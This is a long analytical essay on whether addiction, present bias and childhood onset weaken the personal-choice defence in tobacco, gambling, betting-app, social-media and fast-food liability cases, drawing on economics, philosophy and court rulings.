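Suppose that a cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth 10 when she smokes it and does harm worth 14 later, and that she counts anything in the future at 0.6 of its value. When the cigarette is in front of her, she counts the harm as 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, which is less than 10, so she smokes. The day before, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future. She counts the pleasure as 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the harm as 8.4, so she plans not to smoke.

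| When she judges | Pleasure | Harm | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 6 | 8.4 | Not to smoke |
| With the cigarette in front of her | 10 | 8.4 | To smoke |
| Counting now and later equally | 10 | 14 | Not to smoke |

A person addicted to a product may resolve every day to stop using it and fail each time. A better warning label would not help her, because she already has accurate information about the product.

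At a weight of 0.6, she departs from her plan only when the harm is worth between 10 and about 16.7. If the harm were worth 9, she would want to smoke on either day. If it were worth 18, she would count it as 10.8 and resist even with the cigarette in front of her. A smoker who gets great pleasure from cigarettes, or who expects little harm, may therefore be doing what she always meant to do.

The model also explains why people use penalties to restrict themselves. If the smoker agrees in advance to lose 2 for each cigarette, its pleasure falls to 8, which is less than 8.4, and she abstains. Gruber and Köszegi report a study in which people tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette over a daily limit. Someone who always followed her own plans would not want such a penalty. They also report that 56% of high school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31%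 of the group had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of the seniors who expected to quit were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue.

Teenagers may have misjudged how hard quitting would be, which is a factual mistake rather than a conflict between plans. Gruber and Köszegi admit that their data cannot distinguish their model from Becker and Murphy's, since both predict that smokers respond to announced taxes. In a later paper, *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads* (2002), they describe the evidence as at least as consistent with present bias as with rational addiction.

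The models nevertheless lead to very different policies. If smokers are following a consistent plan, the state should tax cigarettes only for the harm they do to other people. If smokers are present-biased, the tax should also cover the harm they do to themselves, contrary to their long-term wishes. Gruber and Köszegi put that harm at about $30 a pack, roughly 100 times the harm to others, and calculated that even a modest bias would justify a tax at least $1 a pack higher.

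A smoker may want to quit on Monday and choose to smoke on Tuesday, and defenders of personal choice can ask why the first preference should overrule the second. Gruber and Köszegi reply that on Monday she would vote for a tax beginning on Tuesday. This is a better argument for a tax than for damages, because most people are also somewhat present-biased about diet and savings, and a company is not liable for every weakness in its customers. Its responsibility grows if it designs the product to target the moments when their resolve fails.

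### How much control addicts keep

The psychologist Gene Heyman argued in *Addiction* (2009) that addiction is a disorder of choice, not a disease that removes choice. He calls behaviour voluntary if its consequences can change it. Winking is voluntary because people will wink for money, but a reflex blink is not. Heyman used national surveys to show that most people who had ever been addicted to illegal drugs had stopped by their thirties, usually without treatment and often because of money, family or the law. By his test, smoking is also voluntary, since the prospect of a tax reduced it.

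Cigarettes are a harder case for Heyman than illegal drugs. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated that half of people dependent on cocaine had recovered about five years after becoming dependent, compared with about 26 years for nicotine. A person who becomes dependent at 18 and recovers at 44 has kept some control over her smoking, but she has smoked through most of the years when quitting would have protected her most.

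The philosopher Neil Levy agrees that nobody forces addicts to use. In *Autonomy and Addiction* (2006), he argues that addiction damages a person's ability to govern herself over time. An addict may sincerely decide to stop, change her mind when the craving comes, and later return to her original judgment. She smokes each cigarette on purpose, but she cannot make her decisions last. Levy's account closely fits the smoker in the table. It also implies that a court looking only at the moment of purchase will see a willing customer and miss the loss of control.

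Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has also worked in a clinic, argues in *The Purpose in Chronic Addiction* (2012) that many long-term addicts use drugs to relieve distress when they have few other ways of relieving it. They have less control than other people, but they have some, and treatment depends on their using it. She therefore argues that a therapist can hold a patient responsible for his drinking, in the sense of expecting him to change it, without blaming him for it.

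Pickard's distinction weakens a common step in the choice defence. A company's lawyer who proves that a smoker could have quit has shown that the smoker had some control, but not how much blame she deserves for failing to use it. A smoker with a good job and a doctor's help who never tried to stop is more at fault than one who tried eight times while caring for a dying parent. A jury can account for this difference by assigning different shares of fault, but not under a rule that treats addiction as all or nothing.

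### Responsible gambling

*A Science-Based Framework for Responsible Gambling* (Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer, 2004), often called the Reno model, gives an academic version of the gambling industry's choice argument. It holds that the decision to gamble belongs to the individual, who needs enough information to make it properly. It therefore recommends that operators explain the odds, train their staff, and offer tools such as spending limits and self-exclusion, in which a customer asks the company to refuse his bets.

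Hancock and Smith (2017) criticised the model for concentrating on the gambler's conduct and saying too little about dangerous products and the duties of companies and governments. Present bias is another reason to doubt the model. Displaying the odds on a screen helps gamblers who do not know them, but does little for someone who knows them, plans to stop at $50 and then bets $500. A limit set in advance is more useful to that person, but only if he cannot raise it during a losing streak.

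Gambling companies also earn much of their money from the customers whom the model fails to protect. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers accounted for about 40% of spending on gaming machines, with a plausible range of 22% to 60%. In Ontario, Williams and Wood (2004) attributed about 35% of gambling revenue to the 4.8% of people with moderate or severe gambling problems, so the average person in that group spent more than ten times as much as the average person outside it. These estimates are rough because gamblers tend to misreport their losses. Some concentration is also expected, because heavy spending is part of what defines a gambling problem. Even so, a company that depends on these customers for a third of its revenue has a strong financial reason not to help them stop.

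### Machines built for long play

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Many of the gamblers told her that they did not play to win. They wanted to stay in a state they called the machine zone, where their worries and sense of time disappeared, and some found a big win irritating because it interrupted them. Designers worked to increase "time on device". They replaced levers with buttons and coins with credits, and shaped seats and screens so that players would not tire.

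Some features also mislead players about the odds. On older mechanical slot machines, a player could judge the odds by looking at the reels. Modern machines use a computer to choose a result from a longer virtual reel and then display it on the visible one. If each of three visible reels has 22 stops and one jackpot symbol, the chance of a jackpot appears to be 1 in 10,648. If each virtual reel has 64 stops and only one leads to the jackpot symbol, the real chance is 1 in 262,144, about 25 times lower.

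Machines that take bets on many lines at once can make losses look like wins. A player who stakes 100 credits and gets 30 back has lost 70, but the machine may flash and play music. Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010) found that novice players had much the same physical reaction to these losses as to real wins.

The designers Schüll describes could answer that they were giving players what they wanted. That is partly true, since someone who seeks the zone will prefer a smoother machine. Simons suggested judging dangerous rides by whether the person wanted the dangerous version or would have taken a safer one, and that test gives different results for different features of a gambling machine. A gambler may want fast play but can hardly want a false impression of the odds. In 2021 Britain's Gambling Commission banned online slot games from using sounds or images that present a loss as a win,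 which removed a hazard without requiring anyone to give up gambling.

### A request to be refused

Graham Calvert, an English greyhound trainer, asked the bookmaker William Hill in 2006 to stop taking his telephone bets. Its staff failed to do so, and he lost about £2 million over the following months, including £347,000 on a single golf match between the United States and Europe. In *Calvert v William Hill* (2008), the High Court in London held that bookmakers have no general duty to protect problem gamblers from their own gambling. But it held that William Hill had taken on a duty to Calvert when it agreed to exclude him, and had breached it. He still recovered nothing, because the judge found that he would probably have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

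Calvert lost because the court thought the company's failure made no difference in the end, not because he had consented. This reasoning can excuse every seller, since each can argue that the customer would have gone to a rival, and it gives a company little reason to take an exclusion request seriously.

Harry Kakavas, an Australian property developer, lost A$20.5 million playing baccarat at the Crown casino in Melbourne in 2005 and 2006. He had once excluded himself from Crown, but the casino later readmitted him and drew him back with private jet flights and rebates on his losses. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2013), Australia's High Court unanimously rejected his claim that the casino had exploited his addiction. It held that he could make rational decisions in his own interest, including decisions to stay away, and that Crown had not knowingly taken advantage of a weakness. The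 judges added that both sides of a bet hope to profit at the other's expense, so a gambler's loss does not prove exploitation.

Heyman would recognise the court's reasoning, because Kakavas negotiated his terms and sometimes refused to play. Levy would object that a man may be able to refuse to play on many nights and still be unable to keep a decision to stop. Kakavas's wealth and bargaining power also make his case a poor guide to customers who bet their wages on a phone.

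### Betting apps in American courts

Sports betting spread quickly in the United States after the Supreme Court struck down a federal restriction in 2018, and bettors have since sued the companies behind the apps. Courthouse News reported that Sam Antar gambled nearly $25 million in online casinos and said company hosts had tempted him with bonuses although they knew he was a compulsive gambler. The Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal of his suit in April 2025. A Pennsylvania psychiatrist settled another suit in July 2025, according to *DraftKings, Pennsylvania Psychiatrist Settle Gambling Addiction Case* (2025).

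The fullest account of how an app might keep people betting comes from six users of DraftKings, a large American sportsbook. A federal judge, Joseph Leeson, summarised their allegations in a March 2026 opinion, which is attached to their lawyers' filing, Loevy & Loevy's *Notice of Appeal* (2026). The users said the app played celebratory animations even after losing bets, and that the company gave promising customers a personal "VIP host" whose duties included bringing back people who had stopped betting. Kenneth Macek texted his host in October 2023 that he was "already 10 grand in the hole", and the host replied that there was plenty of sport on that weekend.

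Another user, Avi Setton, asked DraftKings to close his account in July 2020. He was able to log in again the next month and lost about $350,000. In November 2024 the company locked him out, explaining that he had requested permanent closure in 2020 and that it could never reopen such an account.

Leeson dismissed nearly all the claims and sent two of Setton's, including one over $45,000 left in his account, to a state court. Legal Newsline's *DraftKings has no duty to protect addicts, court rules* quotes his view that whether to create a duty to design apps differently is "best left to the Pennsylvania General Assembly". He also held that the app, the VIP programme and the promotions were not a single product for product liability purposes. Because he found no duty of care, he did not need to consider whether the bettors had gambled freely, so his ruling barely addresses whether addiction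 undermines consent. The bettors have appealed.

Claims about misleading offers have done better. In February 2026 a Massachusetts judge allowed a class action over a "$1,000 Deposit Bonus" to continue, according to the Public Health Advocacy Institute's *PHAI Prevails in Motion for Summary Judgment Ruling Against DraftKings* (2026), a statement by the bettors' lawyers. Customers had to deposit $5,000 and bet $25,000 within 90 days to earn the bonus, which came only as gambling credit. In April, Leeson (2026) let part of a second suit by some of the same bettors, *Macek v. DraftKings*, go ahead, apparently over "risk-free" bets. A federal judge in Illinois let a similar suit proceed and said that the app's interface could count as a product, according to Bloomberg Law's *DraftKings, FanDuel Cases Push Bounds of Design Defect Case Law*. A New York federal court has rejected both kinds of claim,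 according to Kilpatrick's *Southern District of New York rejects addiction and consumer fraud claims*, a law firm's summary.

Courts already have rules against deceiving customers, and a deceived customer has not accepted the real terms. But an adult who sues over addiction without having been deceived is asking a judge to create a new duty.

Lawyers are now trying to avoid that obstacle by attacking the product's design. In March, the Public Health Advocacy Institute (2026) sued DraftKings, FanDuel and the National Football League in Philadelphia on behalf of two bettors. It argues that microbets, bets on single plays during a game, are defective products that the companies use data and machine learning to promote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one of the bettors, Terry Thompson, lost more than $1.8 million. A law firm involved in a similar suit had recently helped win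 a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google over their platforms, according to Front Office Sports' *Bettors Target 'Microbets' With Suits Against FanDuel, DraftKings* (2026).

The companies answered in July that they have "no duty of care to protect customers from their own lawful wagering", even when it is compulsive (FanDuel's lawyer, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer). Plaintiffs have continued to file new suits. Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* describes a proposed class action in Massachusetts that accuses the company of using artificial intelligence to find people who tend to lose and send them promotions. Tupikova (2026), in *FanDuel and DraftKings Sued in Louisiana Over Betting App Design*, reports that three bettors in Louisiana have called the two companies' apps defective products. No court has yet decided at trial whether these accusations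 are true.

Betting companies hold the data that could show how many of their customers bet against their own wishes. An independent researcher could let a random half of an app's users set a binding limit on the next day's betting. If many chose limits well below what the other half went on to bet, that would be good evidence of present bias, because people who follow their own plans do not need such a limit. If few set one, the result would be less clear, because customers who lose control without expecting to would not set one either.

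### Which choice to judge

The evidence does not show that addiction removes all responsibility. Most smokers eventually quit, and smokers respond to tax increases before they take effect. But an addict has less control than other customers, and a fair judgment should reduce her responsibility, especially if she tried to quit or the seller tried to keep her from quitting.

Defenders of personal choice can argue that a person who knowingly takes up an addictive product could be responsible for what follows, even if he later loses control. We blame a drunk driver because he chose to drink, though he may have little control at the wheel. This argument works only if the first choice was valid. Most smokers made that choice as teenagers, so in their case the argument depends on whether children can consent. It works better for a man who opens a betting account at 35. He has accepted the risk of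 losing his stake and, if he knew about it, perhaps a small risk of addiction, but he has not accepted that the company will pursue him after he tries to leave.

Suppose a gambler loses $20,000 before he has any trouble stopping, $80,000 while he is trying to cut down and his host is sending him bonuses, and $100,000 after he has asked the company to close his account. Under the simplest personal-choice argument, he bears the whole $200,000. Under a graded view, he would bear the first $20,000, share the $80,000 with the company, and bear none of the last $100,000. If the $80,000 were split equally, he would bear $60,000 in total. The equal split is a judgment, and a jury might choose another. But the last $100,000 should not be difficult to assign, because a request to close an account is the clearest refusal a customer can give.

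This approach is harder to apply to smokers, because nobody can tell which cigarettes caused a cancer, and a smoker has no account to ask the company to close.

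## Marketing to minors and the consent of children

A child's acceptance of a danger counts for little under any of the three views of the personal-choice argument. Mill left children out of his principle, Feinberg required a choice to be more voluntary as the stakes rise, and a seller with duties to informed adults owes at least as much to a 12-year-old. But American tort law usually judges a child's conduct against that of a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience, so a jury can put some blame on a 16-year-old who smoked. Few companies would want to rest a case on what a 16-year-old accepted, and they point instead to the decades of adult smoking that followed. The strength of that argument depends on how the habit began and what the company did to start it.

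### The age at which smokers start

The US surgeon general's 2012 report, *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults*, found that 88% of American adults who had ever smoked daily had first tried a cigarette by age 18, and 99% by age 26. Only 1% first tried one later, when most people have finished their education and settled into work.

Birge, Duffy and colleagues (2018) combined eight large surveys in *What Proportion of People Who Try One Cigarette Become Daily Smokers?* and estimated that about 69% of people who had tried a cigarette went on to smoke every day, at least for a time. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because people who took a single puff at school may have forgotten it.

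### Replacement smokers

Cigarette companies lose customers every year to quitting and death, and since few people start smoking as adults, the replacements have to be young. In 1984 Diane Burrows, a researcher at R.J. Reynolds, wrote in an internal report that younger adults were the only source of "replacement smokers", and compared an industry without them to a population that stops having children. She defined younger adults as people aged 18 to 24, who could buy cigarettes legally.

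Internal tobacco company documents discussed teenagers as current or future customers. A 1975 Reynolds memo said that Camel needed a larger share of smokers aged 14 to 24. In 1978 a Lorillard executive wrote of Newport, the company's menthol brand, "The base of our business is the high school student." A 1981 Philip Morris report described teenagers as potential future regular customers.

In the racketeering case, Judge Kessler found that the tobacco companies had intentionally marketed cigarettes to people under 21 to recruit replacement smokers. She rejected the explanation that they had studied teenage smokers for other purposes, such as forecasting sales. Researchers have argued over whether the marketing worked, mostly using evidence about Joe Camel, the cartoon mascot of Camel cigarettes.

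### Joe Camel

Reynolds brought Joe Camel, a cartoon character in sunglasses, into its American advertising in the late 1980s. In December 1991 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published several studies of the campaign. Paul Fischer and colleagues asked 229 children aged 3 to 6, at preschools in Georgia, to match brand logos with pictures of products. About 30% of the 3-year-olds and 91% of the 6-year-olds matched the camel with a cigarette. The 6-year-olds recognized the camel about as well as they did the Disney Channel's logo.

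Joseph DiFranza and colleagues compared 1,055 high school students with 345 adults. Nearly 98% of the students recognised Joe Camel, compared with 72% of the adults, and 58% of the students thought the advertisements looked cool, compared with 40% of the adults. They also claimed that Camel's share of smokers under 18 had risen from 0.5% before the campaign to 32.8%.

Reynolds replied that it was trying to win adult smokers from other brands, and that recognising a logo is different from wanting the product. A Reynolds-funded study by the marketing professor Richard Mizerski found that older children recognised the camel better but liked cigarettes less. The company also subpoenaed the researchers' files and publicised a letter that DiFranza had written to a colleague before the study, saying it could produce "smoking guns" for the national media. Reynolds had stronger complaints about the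 study's method, because all the adults in DiFranza's comparison came from Massachusetts and the 0.5% figure came from earlier surveys of different groups.

National surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed a much smaller change. Among smokers aged 12 to 18 who usually bought their own cigarettes, Camel's share rose from 8.1% in 1989 to 13.3% in 1993, while Marlboro's fell from 68.7% to 60.0%. The first survey came after the campaign began, so it may have missed an early jump. Still, the figures fit Reynolds's claim that smokers were changing brands at least as well as the claim that the camel led children to start smoking. Smoking among American 12th-graders was almost flat during the campaign's first years, at 28.7% in 1988 and 27.8% in 1992, before it climbed to 36.5% in 1997.

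Following the same teenagers over time gives better evidence. John Pierce and colleagues (1998), in *Tobacco Industry Promotion of Cigarettes and Adolescent Smoking*, interviewed 1,752 Californian adolescents in 1993 who had never smoked and said they would not, and interviewed them again in 1996. Those who had a favourite cigarette advertisement in 1993 had almost twice the odds of moving towards smoking, and those who owned or were willing to use a promotional item, such as a branded cap, had nearly three times the odds. Since none of them had smoked in 1993, the result cannot be explained by advertisements appealing to people who already smoke. But teenagers who want a branded cap may differ from their classmates in other ways, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the marketing from their existing tastes.

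The Federal Trade Commission accused Reynolds of unfair advertising in May 1997, and the company retired Joe Camel that summer. Even if the advertisements only persuaded young smokers to switch brands, Reynolds was competing for customers who could not validly consent, so it could hardly rely on their consent as a defence afterwards.

### Caps, magazines and vapes

The 1998 settlement between the cigarette companies and 46 states required payments to the states and also restricted marketing. The companies agreed not to target people under 18, directly or indirectly. They stopped using cartoons in advertising, gave up most outdoor advertising and branded merchandise, and they limited free samples to places that admit only adults.

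Magazine advertisements, shop displays and discounts remained legal. King and Siegel (2001) reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that in 2000 magazine advertisements for the cigarette brands most popular with the young reached more than 80% of young Americans, an average of 17 times each. In 2002 a California judge fined Reynolds $20 million for magazine advertising that reached teenagers about as often as it reached the young adult smokers it was meant for. An appeals court upheld the finding but told the judge to reconsider the size of the fine.

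The settlement did not cover electronic cigarettes. Juul, a small nicotine vape that went on sale in 2015, became popular in schools, and 27.5% of American high school students surveyed in 2019 said they had vaped in the past month. Massachusetts accused its maker of advertising on children's websites, including those of Nickelodeon and Cartoon Network. The company said the product was for adult smokers who wanted an alternative to cigarettes. It agreed to pay $438.5 million to more than 30 states in September 2022, and $462 million to six more and the District of Columbia the following April. It also accepted marketing limits, including a ban on showing anyone under 35 in its advertisements. It settled thousands of private suits and admitted no wrongdoing.

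Juul's reply is somewhat persuasive as a defence of the product, because a smoker who switches may be much safer. But it doesn't explain why the company would advertise on a cartoon website, where few visitors are smokers looking for an alternative.

### Marie Evans

Marketing to children can include free samples as well as advertising. Marie Evans, who grew up in a Boston housing project in the 1950s, testified before she died that Lorillard had given her free Newport cigarettes from the age of nine. At first she swapped them for sweets. She began smoking at 13 and died of lung cancer in 2002, aged 54. Lorillard denied giving cigarettes to children, but in 2010 a jury believed her account and awarded her estate and her son $71 million in compensatory damages and $81 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the compensatory damages to $35 million.

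In *Evans v. Lorillard Tobacco Co.* (2013), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the $35 million in compensatory damages but set aside the punitive award because of trial errors. The parties then settled for $79 million. Lorillard had argued that smokers would not have accepted a cigarette with too little tar and nicotine to be addictive. The court held that the test was whether the safer cigarette would satisfy an informed, rational consumer whose freedom to choose was not substantially impaired by addiction. A company therefore could not defend its design by citing the preferences of smokers it had addicted.

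### Are parents responsible?

Companies often argue that parents are responsible for what children use. Parents control much of a young child's money and time and, unlike manufacturers, they know the child. The argument is strongest where the parent buys the product, which is why food companies rely on it. It is weaker for cigarettes, which teenagers usually smoke out of their parents' sight.

A parent's carelessness does not amount to consent on the child's behalf. Washington State's highest court held in *Scott v. Pacific West Mountain Resort* (1992) that a parent's signature could not waive the negligence claim of a 12-year-old hurt while skiing. Some other states enforce parents' waivers, particularly for community sports. A parent who let a child smoke may also deserve blame, but that does not make the conduct of the company that sold the cigarettes any less wrong.

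The tobacco industry also promoted parental responsibility. Philip Morris ran television advertisements urging parents to talk to their children about smoking. Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006) compared how many of these advertisements ran in different areas with survey responses from more than 100,000 American students. In areas where more had run, older teenagers thought smoking less harmful and were more likely to have smoked in the past month. The comparison cannot prove that the advertisements caused the difference, but it provides no evidence that they helped.

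### A verdict against Meta and YouTube

Social media companies made a version of the parental argument in Los Angeles in early 2026, in the first trial of a young person's claim that the design of their platforms had addicted her. The plaintiff, Kaley G.M., was 20 and had sued in 2023, while a minor. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), though Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) puts Instagram at 11. Both ages are below Instagram's minimum of 13. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, as the defendants.

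Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore attacked the design of the apps, including endless feeds, autoplaying videos, notifications, algorithmic recommendations and filters that alter a user's face. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts. Kaley testified that she had been on social media "all day long" as a child. She said she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many people had liked her posts, and that staying away from the apps felt worse than the bullying she faced on them.

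Meta's internal documents resembled the tobacco memos. According to one quoted by Michigan Public, Meta could do well with teenagers only if it attracted them as "tweens", just before they turned 13. Another recorded that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the age limit was hard to enforce because many people lie about their age. That is a fair point about a child who gets in by lying, but a weaker defence for Meta, since it was measuring how often 11-year-olds came back.

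The companies mainly disputed the cause of her illness. They pointed to medical records describing abuse by her mother and her father's departure when she was 3, and to the lack of a diagnosis of social media addiction. YouTube argued that it was closer to television than to social media. Its data showed that she had spent an average of about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). Both companies also cited their safety tools. Google's lawyer listed parental controls and notification limits, and told jurors that users ultimately control their devices.

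According to Product Law Perspective (2026), the companies also said that no warning would have changed her behaviour, because she kept watching for the content rather than the scrolling. This is a standard answer to a failure-to-warn claim, but it fits badly with the idea that users weigh the risk and accept it. If a warning would have made no difference to a 9-year-old, that is a reason to doubt she was making an informed choice.

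### What the jury found

On 25 March 2026, its ninth day of deliberation, the jury answered yes to the same seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). It found that each company had been negligent in designing or operating its platform, and that each knew, or should have known, that its platform was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise it. It also found that each company had failed to warn adequately where a reasonable company would have done so. For each company, the jury found that both the negligence and the failure to warn were substantial factors in harming Kaley.

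The finding that users would not realise the danger also counters a defence based on common knowledge, at least for children. Some reporters said the jury found the apps to be defective products, but its forms covered negligence and warnings.

The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensatory damages, holding Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages, divided in the same way. In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. The jury split 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on the damages. A civil verdict in California requires at least nine votes.

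Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* had spaces for Meta's and YouTube's shares of responsibility but none for Kaley or her mother. Jurors could consider her home life when they decided whether the apps had harmed her, but could not use it to reduce the companies' shares. In the Florida tobacco trials, by contrast, juries routinely give part of the blame to the smoker. The verdict is good evidence that jurors will hold a platform responsible for harm to a child, but little evidence of how they would treat someone who joined at 30.

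### After the verdict

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial on 9 June. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that she reasoned that Section 230 does not protect design choices and that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed Kaley regardless of the content she saw there. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube filed its own on 13 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). No appeal court appears to have ruled on either appeal by late November.

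No other young person's case has reached a verdict since. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with the next plaintiff, R.K.C., who then dropped the claims against Meta (*Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms*, The Straits Times, 2026). The second trial would have combined the claims of S.J., aged 16, and K.D.B., aged 18, who say they began using YouTube as early as age 3 and other platforms around 9. Meta planned to tell jurors that K.D.B. had used TikTok far more than its own apps and that her personal circumstances had contributed substantially to her troubles (*Meta and Snap face major US legal test*, Anews, 2026). But Meta settled with her during jury selection, and on 2 November Snap, the last defendant, settled with both. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the next such trials should begin in March 2027.

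Public bodies have sued too. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every state and to change its apps for teenagers, including a two-hour daily limit on scrolling. The four companies paid $27 million to a Kentucky school district with fewer than 2,000 students, and in November YouTube was close to a deal worth about $3 billion with school districts nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *YouTube finalising multibillion-dollar settlement with US schools over social media addiction claims*. Meta, TikTok and Snap still face a trial in February over claims by a district in Tucson, Arizona. But a California appeals court refused in November to revive four districts' claims (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

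Lawyers and campaigners disagree about what the settlements mean. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), experts say the companies do not like their chances with juries, and one critic of Snap thinks it feared the release of its documents. Meta says that settlements are an ordinary part of testing cases. Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* relays a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that would put the average payment at $3.5 million, a little less than Meta's share of Kaley's award. Meta seems to have paid roughly what it expected to lose before a jury, which is not an admission of fault.

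### Can an adult ratify a child's choice?

Kaley sued at about 17, so nobody could argue that years of adult use had validated her early choice. Most smokers who sue have smoked for decades as adults. Contract law has long dealt with a similar problem. A person under 18 can make a contract but may cancel it before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, usually by returning whatever remains of the goods. Necessities such as food and shelter are an exception, and the minor must pay a reasonable price for them. A buyer who keeps using the goods as an adult ratifies the contract and can no longer cancel it.

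In *Dodson v. Shrader* (1992), a 16-year-old paid $4,900 for a used truck, kept driving it after a mechanic suspected engine trouble, and asked for all his money back when the engine blew up. The Tennessee Supreme Court let him cancel the purchase, but held that if the deal had been fair, the seller could keep part of the money to cover use of the truck and damage to it. Courts in some other states would have made the seller refund everything.

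The rule does not directly decide injury claims, since cancelling the purchase of a pack of cigarettes recovers only its price. But it gives a reason for treating continued use in adulthood as acceptance. A man who still drives at 25 the truck he bought at 16 can now judge the bargain and is free to return the truck. A dependent smoker can also judge the bargain, but she has no such way to undo her dependence. Contract law treats threats similarly, since someone who signs under threat does not ratify the contract by obeying it while the threat continues.

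Suppose a woman smokes a pack a day from 15 to 45 and then develops lung cancer. She was a minor for three of those thirty years, or 10%. If each year she smoked as an adult counts as her own choice, the company is responsible for at most 10% of the harm. If she would never have smoked without those three years, all of the harm follows from a choice she was too young to make. The 10% figure leaves out how the early years affected her later freedom to choose. Attributing all of the harm to that early choice assumes she could not quit for 27 years, though most smokers do quit eventually.

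How much responsibility an adult bears for a habit she began as a child should depend on her chances to stop. A man of 40 who smokes a few cigarettes at weekends, knows the danger and has never wanted to give up has ratified the choice he made at 15, but a woman who has been dependent since 16 and has spent her adult life trying to quit has not. A company that recruited her at 13 is in a particularly poor position to argue that she has. Social media accounts are easier to give up, in principle, but an adult who stays on an app accepts only the features she knows about, and companies keep changing them.

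A change in the law could show how often adults would make the choice that children make now. In December 2019 Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21, which some states had already done. Researchers could compare smoking rates at age 30 among people who turned 18 just before and just after the change in each state. If the younger group starts later, companies can argue that starting early only brought forward an adult decision. If many of them never start, a large share of the industry's adult customers smoke because of a choice they would not have made as adults. Vaping will complicate the comparison, because its popularity among high school students peaked in 2019.

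## Obesity lawsuits and the laws that stopped them

Two teenagers, Ashley Pelman and Jazlyn Bradley, brought the first obesity suit against a fast-food chain to reach a ruling. In August 2002 they sued McDonald's through their parents in a Bronx court, claiming that its food had made them obese and ill, and asked to represent other New York children who had eaten at its restaurants. Their lawyer, Samuel Hirsch, had sued on behalf of an adult a month earlier but withdrew that case, according to *Cheeseburger Kingpins* (Brown, 2026), a law student's article that argues for letting such claims be heard.

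### What everyone knows about hamburgers

The teenagers made five claims against McDonald's. In two, they alleged that the company deceived customers about the healthiness of its food and in its marketing to children. In the other three, they alleged that it was negligent in selling food high in fat, salt, sugar and cholesterol, in failing to warn of the effects, and in selling addictive food.

In January 2003, Judge Robert Sweet of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed all five claims in *Pelman v. McDonald's Corporation*. He reasoned that the law should not hold a seller liable for harm from hamburgers "unless consumers are unaware of the dangers of eating such food". He considered it common knowledge that fast food is fatty, salty and bad for people. Since "nobody is forced to supersize their meal", he concluded, customers who eat too much fast food cannot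 blame the restaurant.

This is the common-knowledge rule, and Sweet supported it by quoting comment i, which gives butter as an example. He also described the girls' visits as free choices, without asking whether a child can accept such a risk. He took a similar view of drugs, recalling in a footnote that he had publicly opposed criminal penalties for them because he thought adequately informed consumers should be entitled to buy even harmful substances.

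But Sweet agreed that customers needed adequate information, and he gave the teenagers 30 days to amend their complaint. He thought their best argument, which their lawyer had raised too late, was about processing. A Chicken McNugget, which he called a "McFrankenstein creation", contained many ingredients that no home cook uses and twice as much fat per ounce as a hamburger, and a reasonable customer might not know that. McDonald's had warned that a ruling against it would expose pizza parlours, diners and mothers cooking at home to lawsuits, but a ruling based on processing would not affect most of them, because few process food so heavily.

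He also left the addiction claim open. Customers could not be expected to know about the danger of addiction to fast food, as they could about the fat in a hamburger. The claim failed because it was vague. Hirsch had not specified whether the cause was fat and sugar or some additive, whether McDonald's had intended it, or how anyone could tell that the girls were addicted.

### Eight years without a trial

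Hirsch's new complaint left out addiction, and he dropped the failure-to-warn claim shortly before the hearing, which left only the claim of deception. The complaint quoted advertisements for "good basic nutritious food" and alleged that Jazlyn Bradley ate at McDonald's about five times a week, ordering two meals a day.

It also included sales figures, partly from a McDonald's marketing executive's testimony in a British trial. About 22% of customers were "Super Heavy Users", who came at least ten times a month, and they accounted for roughly 75% of sales. On those figures, they spent on average over ten times as much as other customers. This concentration is similar to the one researchers found among gamblers in Ontario, but it does not show that the heavy users wanted to stop.

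Sweet dismissed the case again in September 2003, this time with prejudice. In his second *Pelman* opinion he found that the girls had not linked their illnesses to McDonald's, because they had not told the court what else they ate, how much they exercised, or whether the diseases ran in their families. The only advertisements they had clearly relied on described the fries as cholesterol-free, and he held that these were not misleading.

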